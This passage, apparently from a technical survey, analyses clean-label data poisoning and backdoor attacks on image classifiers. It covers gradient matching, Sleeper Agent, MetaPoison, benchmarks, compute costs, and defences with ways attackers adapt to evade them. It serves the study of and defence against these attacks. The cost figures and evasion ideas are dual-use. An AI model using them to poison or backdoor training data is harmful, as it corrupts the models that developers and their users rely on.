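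Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison than models trained with Adam. Their results support this for Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% to 12% when they switched from Adam to SGD, with data augmentation used in both cases. The same switch raised the success rate of Poison Frogs from 42% to 51%.

The backdoors were also sensitive to the patch. Shrinking it from 8 × 8 to 3 × 3 pixels cut the hidden-trigger attack's success rate from 69% to 20%. The visible-patch attack's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when it used the hidden-trigger attack's pattern, though Sleeper Agent later worked with many random patterns.

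### The benchmark's rules

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues published a standard test based on these lessons. It fixes 100 cases in advance, so that no attack benefits from easier targets, and limits every pixel change to 8. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker gets 500 poisons, and the victims train for 200 epochs with augmentation. For fine-tuning, the attacker gets 25 poisons among 2,500 images and a network pretrained on CIFAR-100.

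In one version of the fine-tuning test, the victim uses the attacker's own feature extractor, and in the other it uses an extractor with a different architecture. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time in the first and 8.5% in the second, so an attack's score in one version is a poor guide to its score in the other.

The 25 poisons make up 10% of one class. To see whether that was realistic, the researchers searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied about eight images on average, ranging from five for frogs to 14 for dogs. An attacker with one popular website might therefore come close to 10% of a class, but few could control much more.

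On the benchmark's public page, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues require anyone who wants to be ranked to publish all 100 sets of poisons, which lets others train new victims without recomputing the attack. Researchers may tune their methods to fixed cases, so Geiping and colleagues recommend drawing new targets and class pairs, although their own experiments kept the same ten.

### How to read a success rate

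If $N$ trials are independent and a share $\hat p$ of them succeed, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

At a 50% success rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 trials, 9 points with 30 and 16 points with 10. Poison Frogs and Convex Polytope originally had 30 and 50 trials per experiment, and the hidden-trigger attack had 10 on CIFAR-10. The formula misleadingly gives an error of zero when every trial fails, so Schwarzschild and colleagues use $\hat p=1/2$ when there are fewer than five successes or failures. Their tables therefore list some results as 0% with an error of 5 points.

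The difference between two measured success rates is also less certain than either rate alone. For two rates near 50%, each from 100 separate trials, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a 14-point gap is only moderately strong evidence. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a 25% success rate for gradient matching on the benchmark's MobileNetV2 victims, while Geiping and colleagues measured 36% for the same attack on the same cases.

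Geiping and colleagues' result of 32.5% comes from 80 victim models, eight for each of ten cases, and each case has a different target. If each model were an independent trial, the error would be about 5 points. They instead calculated the error from the ten case averages and got 12.27 points, about what 15 independent trials would give. Training more victim models on the same poisons would hardly reduce the error, because most of the variation is between cases. Even with unlimited models per case it would be about 12 points, while doubling the number of cases would cut it to about 9.

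Randomness in the victim's training matters too, especially for targets of medium difficulty. For one target bird, Huang and Geiping trained 300 victims on each set of poisons, and about half of each 300 misclassified the bird. A researcher who trained only one victim could have reported a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

The effect of the class pair is harder to assess. Huang and Geiping's survey of all pairs used only ten victims per pair, so the result for any one pair could easily be 15 points off. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success changes dramatically with the class pair, but their own check found smaller differences than that suggests. Poison Frogs scored 80% and Convex Polytope 83% on the pairs from the original papers, compared with 92% and 88% on random pairs, so the original researchers had evidently not chosen unusually easy pairs.

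### Optimizing for the worst nearby model

Adding surrogates covers more of the ways in which a victim might train, but it never covers them all. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, aim at the least favourable outcome instead. Ideally, the attacker would consider all weights that fit the poisoned data well and lower the attacker's loss at the worst of them. That search is too hard, so He and colleagues look only within a small distance $\rho$ of one trained model, with weights $\theta^*$:

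$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal{A}(\theta^*+v)$$

The worst shift $v$ is approximately $\rho\,a/\|a\|$, where $a$ is the adversarial gradient at $\theta^*$. The attacker moves the weights by this amount, recomputes the adversarial gradient there and uses it in ordinary gradient matching. To a first approximation, the new gradient is

$$a+\rho\,H_{\mathcal{A}}\,\frac{a}{\|a\|}$$

where $H_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss. Take the earlier adversarial gradient of (3, 4), with $\rho=0.05$, and suppose the attacker's loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and none along the second. The shift is (0.03, 0.04), and the new gradient is (6, 4). The poisons now push harder on the first weight, where a small difference between surrogate and victim could undo the most progress.

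The approximation leaves out much of the uncertainty it is meant to address. It includes only models with the surrogate's architecture and nearly the same weights, but training from a new random start can produce very different weights. The method also includes no check that the shifted weights still fit the training data.

It nevertheless improved gradient matching in all twelve settings that He and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, success rose from 72.9% to 80.1% at a bound of 16 and from 35.4% to 48.4% at a bound of 8. Each figure has an error of about three points, so the first gain alone could be chance, but the gains across all twelve settings make a real improvement likely. The choice of $\rho$ matters, since a value of 0.5 reduced success to 69.3%.

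He and colleagues then varied the victim's training while keeping the surrogate the same. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, so the victim rarely trains on an unblended poison with only its own label. Cutout blanks out a random square in each image. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training toward weights around which the training loss stays low.

| Victim's training | Gradient matching | With sharpness-aware step | Sleeper Agent | With sharpness-aware step |
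|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 73.1% | 80.1% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Adam | 80.2% | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| Cutout | 82.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Mixup | 58.4% | 65.5% | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| SAM | 74.3% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 85.3% |

Only mixup weakened both attacks substantially. Souri and colleagues had found a similar result for Sleeper Agent, whose success fell from 85% to 70%. The sharpness-aware step raises success by two to eight points in every row, but it does not make the attacks less sensitive to the change in training. Mixup lowered gradient matching's success by 14.7 points without the step and 14.6 with it. The method therefore seems to make poisons stronger in general rather than specifically more tolerant of unfamiliar training.

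Training time also affects the results. Geiping and colleagues reported a 90% success rate for gradient matching after 40 epochs. He and colleagues got a lower rate, which they attribute to training their victim models for 160 epochs. In their own comparison, success also fell slightly with longer training. The backdoor still worked after 500 epochs.

### Victims that use adversarial training

Adversarial training changes what the victim learns from more deeply than crops do. At each step, the training software alters every image to raise its loss as much as possible within a small radius $\varepsilon_0$, then trains on the altered version:

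$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_0}\;\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

Developers use adversarial training to make models resistant to manipulated test images. A victim who trains this way never uses the training gradient that the attacker matched.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, adapted gradient matching to such victims. Their surrogate also uses adversarial training, and the attacker minimizes

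$$\mathcal{B}(\delta)-\lambda\,\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

The second term gives the poisons a high loss from the start. The victim's software can then raise that loss only a little by altering them, so their gradients should stay close to the ones the attacker computed.

The researchers derive this objective from a triangle inequality for the matching loss, but the cosine loss doesn't satisfy one. Two perpendicular gradients have a loss of 1, but each has a loss of only 0.29 with a gradient halfway between them, so the two smaller losses add up to less than 1. The objective is therefore a reasonable heuristic, not an upper bound on the loss the attacker cares about.

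They tested it with $\varepsilon_0=2$ and a perturbation bound of 16, using the same ten CIFAR-10 cases as Geiping and colleagues. The surrogate was always a ResNet-18.

| Dataset and victim | Original gradient matching | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, adversarial training | 0% | 62.5% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18, adversarial training | 32.5% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11, adversarial training | 0% | 0% |
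| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ordinary training | 95% | 40% |

An attacker evidently has to know how the victim will train, because each version of the attack works poorly against the kind of victim the other was designed for. The adapted version also needs many poisons. Its budget was 4% of CIFAR-10, equal to 40% of a class, and 0.5% of TinyImageNet, equal to an entire class. The radius of 2 is mild, since researchers often use 8 on CIFAR-10. The attack transferred to two other forms of adversarial training with the same radius, succeeding 56.7% of the time against each.

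Longer adversarial training made the poisons more effective, whereas He and colleagues saw the opposite trend in ordinary training. With one set of poisons at a 1% budget, none of eight victim models misclassified the target after 40 epochs, but five did after 60 and all eight did after 80. Over the same period, the models became less accurate on manipulated test images, a sign that they were memorizing their training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this overfitting strengthens the poisons, but they tested only one target.

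### Removing the effect after training

A victim who discovers the poisons can remove their influence by deleting them and retraining from scratch. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data would take less compute, but it may not remove much of that influence, because a model that already fits the clean images has small gradients on them and its weights hardly change.

The approximation used earlier for short look-aheads shows which effects should persist. Suppose the poisons have shifted the weights along a direction in which the clean loss has curvature $h$. After $K$ further steps of size $\alpha$ on clean data, a share of the shift remains equal to

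$$(1-\alpha h)^K$$

After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, almost none of a parameter shift remains in a direction with curvature 1, but 90% remains if the curvature is 0.01. Clean fine-tuning should therefore remove the poisons' effects in steep directions and leave most of them in flat ones. A higher learning rate would remove them faster but could disrupt what the model has learned.

Machine unlearning is meant to do better by also using the deleted examples. Its methods adjust a trained model to resemble one that never saw those examples, with much less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several of these methods on models including image classifiers and language models. The poisons included targeted ones made by gradient matching. One of the methods continues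 training on the remaining clean data.

None of the methods reliably removed the poisons' effects across these tests, even with ample compute. The victim here knows exactly which examples to remove, which is the hardest thing to find out about a clean-label attack. A victim who has identified only some of the poisons can't rely on retraining either, because the remaining ones may be enough for the attack to succeed again.

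## What the attacks cost to compute

In 2020, Huang and Geiping noted that MetaPoison took far more computing power than altering a test image to fool a trained model. They expected this to give researchers time to develop defences. Gradient matching eliminated most of this computation the same year.

The compute each attack needs is easiest to compare in epochs of ordinary training. One epoch is one forward and backward pass of every training image through one network.

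### What one update of the poisons needs

| Attack | Images processed | Networks | Training steps differentiated | Held in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Poisons only | 1 | None | One set of weights and the adversarial gradient |
| Sleeper Agent | Poisons only, but all the data at each retraining | 1 | None | The same |
| MetaPoison | All the training data | 24 | 2 at a time | 24 sets of weights and the intermediate results of two steps |
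| REPLAY | All the training data | 1, newly trained | The whole run | A few dozen saved training states |

All four attacks need second-order passes, which compute a training gradient and then differentiate it. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, such a pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

One set of ResNet-18 weights takes up about 45 megabytes, as does the adversarial gradient. MetaPoison's 24 sets of weights take up about 1.1 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), so its main requirement is computing time.

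### Two counts for MetaPoison

Geiping and colleagues estimated MetaPoison's cost in epochs. For every update, each surrogate takes two look-ahead steps and one clean training step, and they treat each step as a full epoch. They double the total because the attacker has to differentiate through the look-ahead. With 60 updates and 24 surrogates, this gives

$$3\times 2\times 60\times 24 = 8{,}640$$

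The surrogates also need pretraining, for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 23 epochs. The paper gives the sum as 253, but it is 276, so the total is 8,916 epochs rather than the printed 8,893. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

Huang and Geiping give a smaller figure of 2 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison. The two counts are the same for the look-ahead. The larger count's other 2,880 epochs are the clean training between updates, which Huang and Geiping leave out. Geiping and colleagues also double this part, although the attacker doesn't differentiate through it. Counting it once would lower their total to 7,476.

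It matters more whether passes are counted over poisons alone or over all images. MetaPoison processes poisons in batches with clean images, so at a 1% poison budget each pass over a poison comes with passes over 99 clean images. For 500 poisons, 5,760 passes each make 2.9 million passes over poisons but 288 million over all images. Huang and Geiping compare the 5,760 passes per poison with the 12,000 that Shafahi and colleagues reported for feature collision, and conclude that the two attacks require similar amounts of computation apart from pretraining. But feature collision processes only the poisons, so MetaPoison needs about 48 times as many passes when all images are counted.

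Neither count fits the running times well. Huang and Geiping report that 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six GPU-hours, or five with surrogates that were already pretrained. Pretraining therefore took about an hour, or 13 seconds per epoch. At that speed, the 1,440 clean epochs between updates would fill the other five hours and leave no time for the look-ahead. Rounding could explain part of the mismatch, and the program may do less work than described. The epoch count probably overestimates the running time by a factor of several.

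### What gradient matching saves

Gradient matching needs one second-order pass over the poisons at each step and never processes the clean images once the surrogate is trained. With $R$ restarts of $M$ steps each, $P$ poisons and $N$ training images, and with the same doubling for second-order work, the cost of computing the poisons is about

$$2RM\,\frac{P}{N}\ \text{epochs}$$

The standard attack uses eight restarts of 250 steps each. With a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, this takes 40 epochs, and training the surrogate takes another 40, for a total of 80. MetaPoison takes more than 100 times as many.

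The saving in computation is larger on ImageNet, where budgets are smaller and the attacker can download a trained network. A 0.1% budget requires about four epochs of computation, and a 0.05% budget about two. Geiping and colleagues report that their attack runs in under four GPU-hours and estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days, at least 3,000 times as long.

Nobody ran MetaPoison on ImageNet, so the 500-day estimate depends on the epoch count. It works out to about 80 minutes per ImageNet epoch on one GPU. At that rate, gradient matching's four hours would equal three epochs, which is consistent with the formula. If the epoch count were six times too high, MetaPoison would still need more than 80 GPU-days, about 500 times as long as gradient matching.

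### What restarts, ensembles and retraining add back

Much of the computation that gradient matching saves comes from training a single surrogate only once. Later versions of the attack use some of that computation to achieve higher success rates. The table counts computation the same way for 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, with 40 epochs each time a surrogate is trained or retrained.

| Attack | Training surrogates (epochs) | Computing poisons (epochs) | Total |
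|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, one start | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Gradient matching, eight starts | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Gradient matching, eight networks and eight starts | 320 | 320 | 640 |
| Sleeper Agent, no retraining | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Sleeper Agent, four rounds of retraining | 200 | 5 | 205 |
| Sleeper Agent, eight rounds | 360 | 5 | 365 |
| Sleeper Agent, four networks, no retraining | 160 | 20 | 180 |
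| Sleeper Agent, four networks, four rounds | 800 | 20 | 820 |
| MetaPoison | 276 | 8,640 | 8,916 |

Retraining takes up nearly all of Sleeper Agent's computing time because it processes all the data, while restarts take little time because they process only the poisons. Retraining is still a better use of a fixed amount of computing time than adding networks. Four networks without retraining require nearly as much computation as one network with four rounds of retraining, but Souri and colleagues measured a success rate of 75% with the four networks and 85% with the single retrained network. Using four networks with four rounds of retraining quadruples the computation for a gain of about three points, which is within the margin of error.

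On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent starts from a downloaded network but retrains it twice, for 80 epochs each time. At 80 minutes per epoch, those 160 epochs would take about nine days on one GPU, more than 50 times as long as gradient matching. Souri and colleagues used two to four newer GPUs, so their runs took less time.

Geiping and colleagues decided against ensembles on ImageNet because training one extra surrogate for 40 epochs would take about 53 GPU-hours, compared with less than four to compute the poisons. However, an attacker who wants surrogates of different designs can download trained networks from public collections. Each additional surrogate then requires only more passes over the poisons.

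Attackers who have to train a surrogate themselves may not need all the victim's data. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) uses gradient matching to attack image search networks that turn images into short codes. A surrogate trained on a tenth of the victim's data was good enough for the attack. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training it took about 80 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for the full model.

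### The price of an exact gradient

To compute one hypergradient through a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY needs about $1+\log_k T$ training runs and stores about $k\log_k T$ states, where the attacker chooses $k$.

One of Engstrom and colleagues' runs, which trained a model to match images with captions, had 3,125 steps. With $k=5$, $\log_5 3{,}125$ is 5, so one hypergradient would need six training runs and 25 saved states. Counting each step and state individually, as in the earlier eight-state example, gives slightly lower figures of four training runs (12,500 steps) and 21 states. At ResNet-18's 90 megabytes per state, 21 states take up about 1.9 gigabytes, while saving all 3,125 would take 280 gigabytes.

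The second-order passes add to this. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so differentiating through a training step takes roughly one and a half to two times as much compute as running it. One hypergradient for the 3,125-step run would therefore take as much compute as about six to eight training runs.

Engstrom and colleagues used shorter training runs, of 12 epochs, in their poisoning experiment. If the attacker saves enough states to need only three training runs per hypergradient, each update takes roughly 50 to 60 epochs. Sixty updates, as many as MetaPoison makes, would take 3,000 to 3,600 epochs. That is fewer than MetaPoison needs, even though the attacker differentiates through the entire run instead of two steps, because each update uses one network instead of 24. The total is still about 40 times what gradient matching needs.

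### The same attacks on newer hardware

Geiping and colleagues timed their attacks on the RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU from 2018. The RTX 4090, from 2022, can perform about six times as many 32-bit operations per second at its peak. If an attack sped up by that factor, the ImageNet poisons would take about 40 minutes to compute instead of four hours, but actual gains are often smaller. Much of the progress in newer GPUs comes from low-precision arithmetic, which the current version of REPLAY can't use. REPLAY also lacks the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training.

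*VENENA* (2025), a system for sending secret messages over wireless links, uses gradient matching with several surrogates trained on CIFAR-10. On an RTX 4090, it ran 500 steps on each of 5,000 images at a rate of 3.15 images per second, which takes about 26 minutes. At the same speed per step, the standard attack with 500 poisons, 250 steps and eight restarts would take about 11 minutes.

Xu and colleagues report that a gradient-matching experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 took up to 1 hour 40 minutes, and that experiments on TinyImageNet with VGG16 took up to 3 hours 10 minutes. These times appear to include training victim models, which an attacker can skip. Their feature-collision experiments on pretrained networks took about a minute.

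*Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, puts the cloud price of 76 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU, at $75–150, or about $1–2 per hour. The table uses those rates to convert these times into dollars, and cautiously assumes that an H200 is no faster than the GPU in the original experiment.

| Attack | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | under 4 | under $8 |
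| MetaPoison, CIFAR-10 | 6 | $6–12 |
| Sleeper Agent, ImageNet (estimate) | about 210 | $210–420 |
| MetaPoison, ImageNet (estimate) | over 12,000 | over $12,000–24,000 |

On an H200 that was five times as fast, even MetaPoison on ImageNet might cost only a few thousand dollars.

### Whether cost still limits an attacker

Computing the poisons is no longer a serious obstacle for a single attack on an image classifier of this size. Some backdoor attacks need almost no computation. For example, Yang and colleagues generate their checkerboard trigger from a formula, so the attacker doesn't need to train a surrogate or optimize anything.

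Testing the poisons can take more compute than making them. Testing them on ImageNet requires training a victim model, which at 40 epochs takes more than ten times as long as the attack itself. Choosing an easy target can also take a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues rank targets by training 100 clean models for 40 epochs each. This total of 4,000 epochs takes 50 times as much compute as a standard gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, although one set of models can rank every test image.

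Developing a new attack takes far more compute than running one from published code. The experiments reported in *Pick Your Poison* took 5,000–8,000 GPU-hours, and preliminary work roughly doubled that.

Cost still matters when the victim trains a very large model and the attacker wants exact gradients. If one training run costs $10 million and has 3,125 steps, a single hypergradient from REPLAY with $k=5$ would cost roughly $60–80 million, and the attack needs many of them. An attacker would have to compute the poisons on a much smaller model and hope they transfer to the large one.

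## Defences and how well they work

Poisons take little compute to make, so anyone who trains on public images needs a defence. A defence can act on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the finished model. Most defences stop many of the published attacks but make the model somewhat less accurate. Few researchers have tested their defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poisons to get past it.

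### Filters that look for unusual features

A filter typically computes each image's features with a network trained on the suspect data, discards the outliers and trains a second network on the rest. The spectral signatures method finds the direction $v$ in which a class's features vary most and discards the images with the highest scores

$$\big(v^\top(\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\big)^2$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the features. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by their features and discards the smaller one. Deep k-NN discards an image when its label disagrees with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space.

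These filters are suited to detecting feature collision, which moves many poisons close to the target in feature space. Gradient matching constrains only the sum of the poisons' gradients, so each poison can keep features typical of its class.

The table gives Souri and colleagues' results for Sleeper Agent at a bound of 16 and Yang and colleagues' results for gradient matching at a bound of 8. It includes private training, a defence that acts during training.

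| Defence | Sleeper Agent: success | Sleeper Agent: accuracy | Gradient matching: success | Gradient matching: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% | 45% | 95% |
| Spectral signatures | 37% | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Activation clustering | 15% | 72% | 11% | 91% |
| Private training | 13% | 70% | 2% | 81% |

Activation clustering wastes clean data because it discards part of every class, including classes with no poisons. Spectral signatures worked better against gradient matching than one would expect from the argument about features, perhaps because the attack is weaker at a perturbation bound of 8 and fails once a few important poisons are removed.

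The attackers in these tests did not account for the filters. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that, while computing the poisons, an attacker can also minimize any anomaly measure that a filter uses.

A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that a filter found the poisons. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) ran Deep k-NN on a training set with 500 gradient-matching poisons. It removed only 31 of them and 464 clean images, but attack success fell from 65% to 3% and accuracy from 92% to 86%. In a similar test by Han and colleagues, Deep k-NN removed only 19 poisons and about 186 clean images, but attack success fell from 75% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%. Removing 1% of the data or less should not lower accuracy by five or six points. The defended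 models were probably trained differently from the undefended ones, which may also explain part of the fall in attack success.

### Comparing images with verified examples

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a few images that an expert has already verified as clean or poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 tests there were 22: two clean images from each class and two poisons. A feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 measures the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between each remaining image $i$ and each verified image $j$. The estimated probability that image $i$ is a poison is

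$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. With 20 clean examples and two poisons, and equal similarities within each group, an image must be more similar to the poisons by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. For $\tau=13$, one of two values that the paper reports, this gap is 0.18.

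SAGE found an average of 480 to 496 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, depending on the perturbation bound, and removed fewer than 900 images in total. The attack succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. Accuracy again fell by about five points, so the number of poisons found is better evidence that SAGE works than the drop in attack success.

SAGE was less effective against trigger-based attacks. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13% and those of three versions of Wicked Oddities from 90–94% to 27–46%. The tests did not include Sleeper Agent.

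The first two poisons are hard to find. At a 1% budget, an expert who recognized every poison would have to inspect about 200 random images on average. The professional annotators mentioned at the start would have to inspect more than 1,400 at their detection rate. They could also mistakenly verify some poisons as clean, and Han and colleagues did not test how this would affect SAGE. The clean examples also need to cover every class. When the researchers drew them at random, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500–2,200 clean images instead of roughly 200.

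Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but did not run any. An attacker who doesn't know the extractor's weights or which images the expert will verify could still make the poisons less similar to one another. This would undermine the assumption that two known poisons are enough to find the rest.

### Detecting poisons before fine-tuning

A victim who fine-tunes a pretrained network already has a feature extractor that the poisons have not influenced. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, use it to compare images at every depth of the network. At each batch normalization layer $l$, they record the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of every channel for an image $x$, and the same figures for each class $c$ as a whole. The distance between them is

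$$d(x,c)=\sum_l\gamma_l\Big[\beta\,D\big(\mu_l(x),\mu_l(c)\big)+(1-\beta)\,D\big(\sigma_l^2(x),\sigma_l^2(c)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is one minus the cosine similarity, and $\gamma_l$ and $\beta$ are weights. If an image is closest to a class other than the one on its label, the defender removes it.

The method reduced gradient matching's average success rate across four architectures to about 4%, counting only attacks that had worked without a defence. Accuracy with the method was 89.55%, compared with 89.64% for models trained on clean data. In the same test, the attack still succeeded 48% of the time against deep k-NN and 66% of the time against spectral signatures.

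These poisons were easier to detect than those aimed at training from scratch. When only the last layer trains, matching gradients is close to matching features, so effective poisons have features similar to those of the target's class. Plots by De Gaspari and colleagues show this overlap. The researchers used one pair of classes, ships and frogs, with 30 targets. Their attacker knew the feature extractor and the training data but did not try to evade the detector. An attacker with the same extractor could compute the distances the detector uses and penalize them while optimizing the poisons.

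### Cleaning every image with a generative model

Purification alters every training image, so the defender doesn't have to identify the poisoned ones. Hong and colleagues add random noise to each image and remove it with a single step of a pretrained diffusion model. The noise drowns out the attacker's small pixel changes, and the model restores a plausible picture without them.

| Noise level | Gradient matching: success | Accuracy | Sleeper Agent: success | Accuracy |
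|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 92% | 35% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 87% | 17% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 72% | 8% | 73% |

These results are for training from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16. They are a weak test of protection against Sleeper Agent, which succeeded only 35% of the time without a defence, compared with 85% in the original tests. When the victim started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, gradient matching's success rate fell to 14% without purification, and to 4% with purification at a noise level of 0.1, with 84% accuracy.

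How well denoising works also depends on how the perturbation is limited. Hong and colleagues also tested attacks that limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value, which allows larger changes to a few pixels. At a noise level of 0.1, gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time and Sleeper Agent 67%. The stronger noise reduced these rates to 10% and 20%, but accuracy fell to 72%. No attacker in these tests optimized the poisons to survive the denoising.

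Later methods report smaller losses in accuracy. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) encodes each image with a fixed set of 512 learned patterns and then reconstructs it. These patterns cannot represent most fine perturbations. The paper reports that gradient matching never succeeded, with classifier accuracy above 91%, and that Narcissus succeeded 1.64% of the time, with accuracy at 94.6%. The generative model trained on the same poisoned data as the classifier, so the defender did not need a clean dataset.

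*ECLIPSE* (2024) uses diffusion to purify data poisoned by clean-label availability attacks, and reports that the defence withstood an adaptive attack. It is less effective against convolution-based perturbations that have no size limit. These results support using purification against small perturbations, but they do not directly apply to attacks that target a single image or use a hidden trigger.

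### Limiting the influence of each example

Differentially private training limits how much any one image can affect the model. For a batch of $B$ images with gradients $g_i$, a training step becomes

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\alpha}{B}\Big(\sum_i\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\xi\Big)$$

The division shortens any gradient longer than $C$, and $\xi$ is random noise. Poisons therefore can't gain extra influence through unusually long gradients, and the noise obscures the direction their gradients share. But the model also learns less from rare, legitimate images, which is one reason accuracy falls so far.

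Private training protects fine-tuned networks less consistently. Geiping and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 85% of the time with enough noise to lower accuracy to 70%. Hong and colleagues, using different privacy settings, measured a 7% success rate at 94% accuracy. An attacker can adapt by applying the same clipping and noise while computing the poisons. Geiping and colleagues write that gradient matching had already been adapted to private training in this way, so results against the standard attack overstate the protection.

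### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues based their defence, EPIC, on their finding that only a few poisons matter when a model trains from scratch, and that those poisons have isolated gradients. They attribute this isolation to the poisons starting from different photographs, which makes their gradients take different paths towards the adversarial gradient.

To find such examples, EPIC picks $k$ representative images, called medoids, that minimize

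$$\sum_i\min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

where $S$ is the set of medoids. It assigns every image to the nearest medoid in its class and drops the medoids that attract no other image. If the gradients were the single numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 5, three medoids would be 0.1, either 1.0 or 1.1, and 5. The example at 5 would be alone, so EPIC would drop it. A fourth medoid would also isolate at least one ordinary example, which is why using more medoids removes more clean data.

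EPIC repeats this every few epochs after an initial period of normal training. To save time, it uses the gradient with respect to the last layer's input instead of with respect to all the weights. Dropping the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence worked less well, because effective poisons don't reliably stand out on either measure.

At a perturbation bound of 8, EPIC reduced gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 1%, and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%. In a separate test at a bound of 16, 90% of attacks succeeded without a defence and accuracy was 92%. With EPIC, all 20 attacks failed and accuracy was 89%. EPIC also reduced Sleeper Agent's success rate from 79% to 12%, and accuracy from 94% to 88%. It adds little training time because later epochs use fewer images.

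Han and colleagues found that, with gradient-matching poisons at a bound of 8, EPIC discarded about 19,400 of the 50,000 images but only 58 of the 500 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 194. The attack's success rate still fell from 75% to 10%. EPIC may have removed the few poisons that made the attack work, as Yang and colleagues' theory predicts, but the counts alone can't confirm this.

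Discarding so much data does more harm when the victim has little of it. De Gaspari and colleagues tried EPIC on a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class. It stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% with the two milder settings, and to 33% or less with the strongest.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, dropping isolated examples keeps the training loss close to its usual course. The proof does not cover whether this removes the poisons. They suggest that an attacker could adapt by choosing or computing poisons whose gradients form clusters, but they did not test this. They expect that optimizing how the gradients change during training would take too much computation to be practical.

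### Training on poisons, noise and blended images

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning, so that the model practises resisting the attack while it learns. For each batch, the defender:

1. randomly assigns about three-quarters of the images to act as poisons and the rest as targets;
2. picks a wrong label for the targets;
3. runs five steps of gradient matching on the poisons, using the model's current weights;
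4. trains on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets, all with their correct labels.

In another test, an adaptive attacker trained the surrogate with the same defence and settings. Gradient matching's success rate fell from 90% to zero in 20 trials, though a true rate of up to about 14% would be compatible with that result. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, and training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 69.5% to 10%, and accuracy fell from 86% to 81%. The attacker did worse when the poisoning program also simulated the defence's perturbations, because these made the optimization too difficult.

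This is the best evidence from adaptive attacks for any of these defences against gradient matching, but it covers only one way of adapting the attack, and the researchers did not test Sleeper Agent. Weaker versions of the defence reduce accuracy less but also protect less. When Yang and colleagues used a quarter of each batch as poisons, 35% of attacks with a perturbation bound of 16 still worked.

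Ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered test images, gave conflicting results at a radius of 4. Souri and colleagues found that Sleeper Agent succeeded 53% of the time, with model accuracy at 89%. Hong and colleagues measured a 6% success rate for the same attack, with model accuracy at 69%, and a 2% success rate for gradient matching. Zhang and colleagues also showed that an attacker can adapt to this defence by modifying gradient matching.

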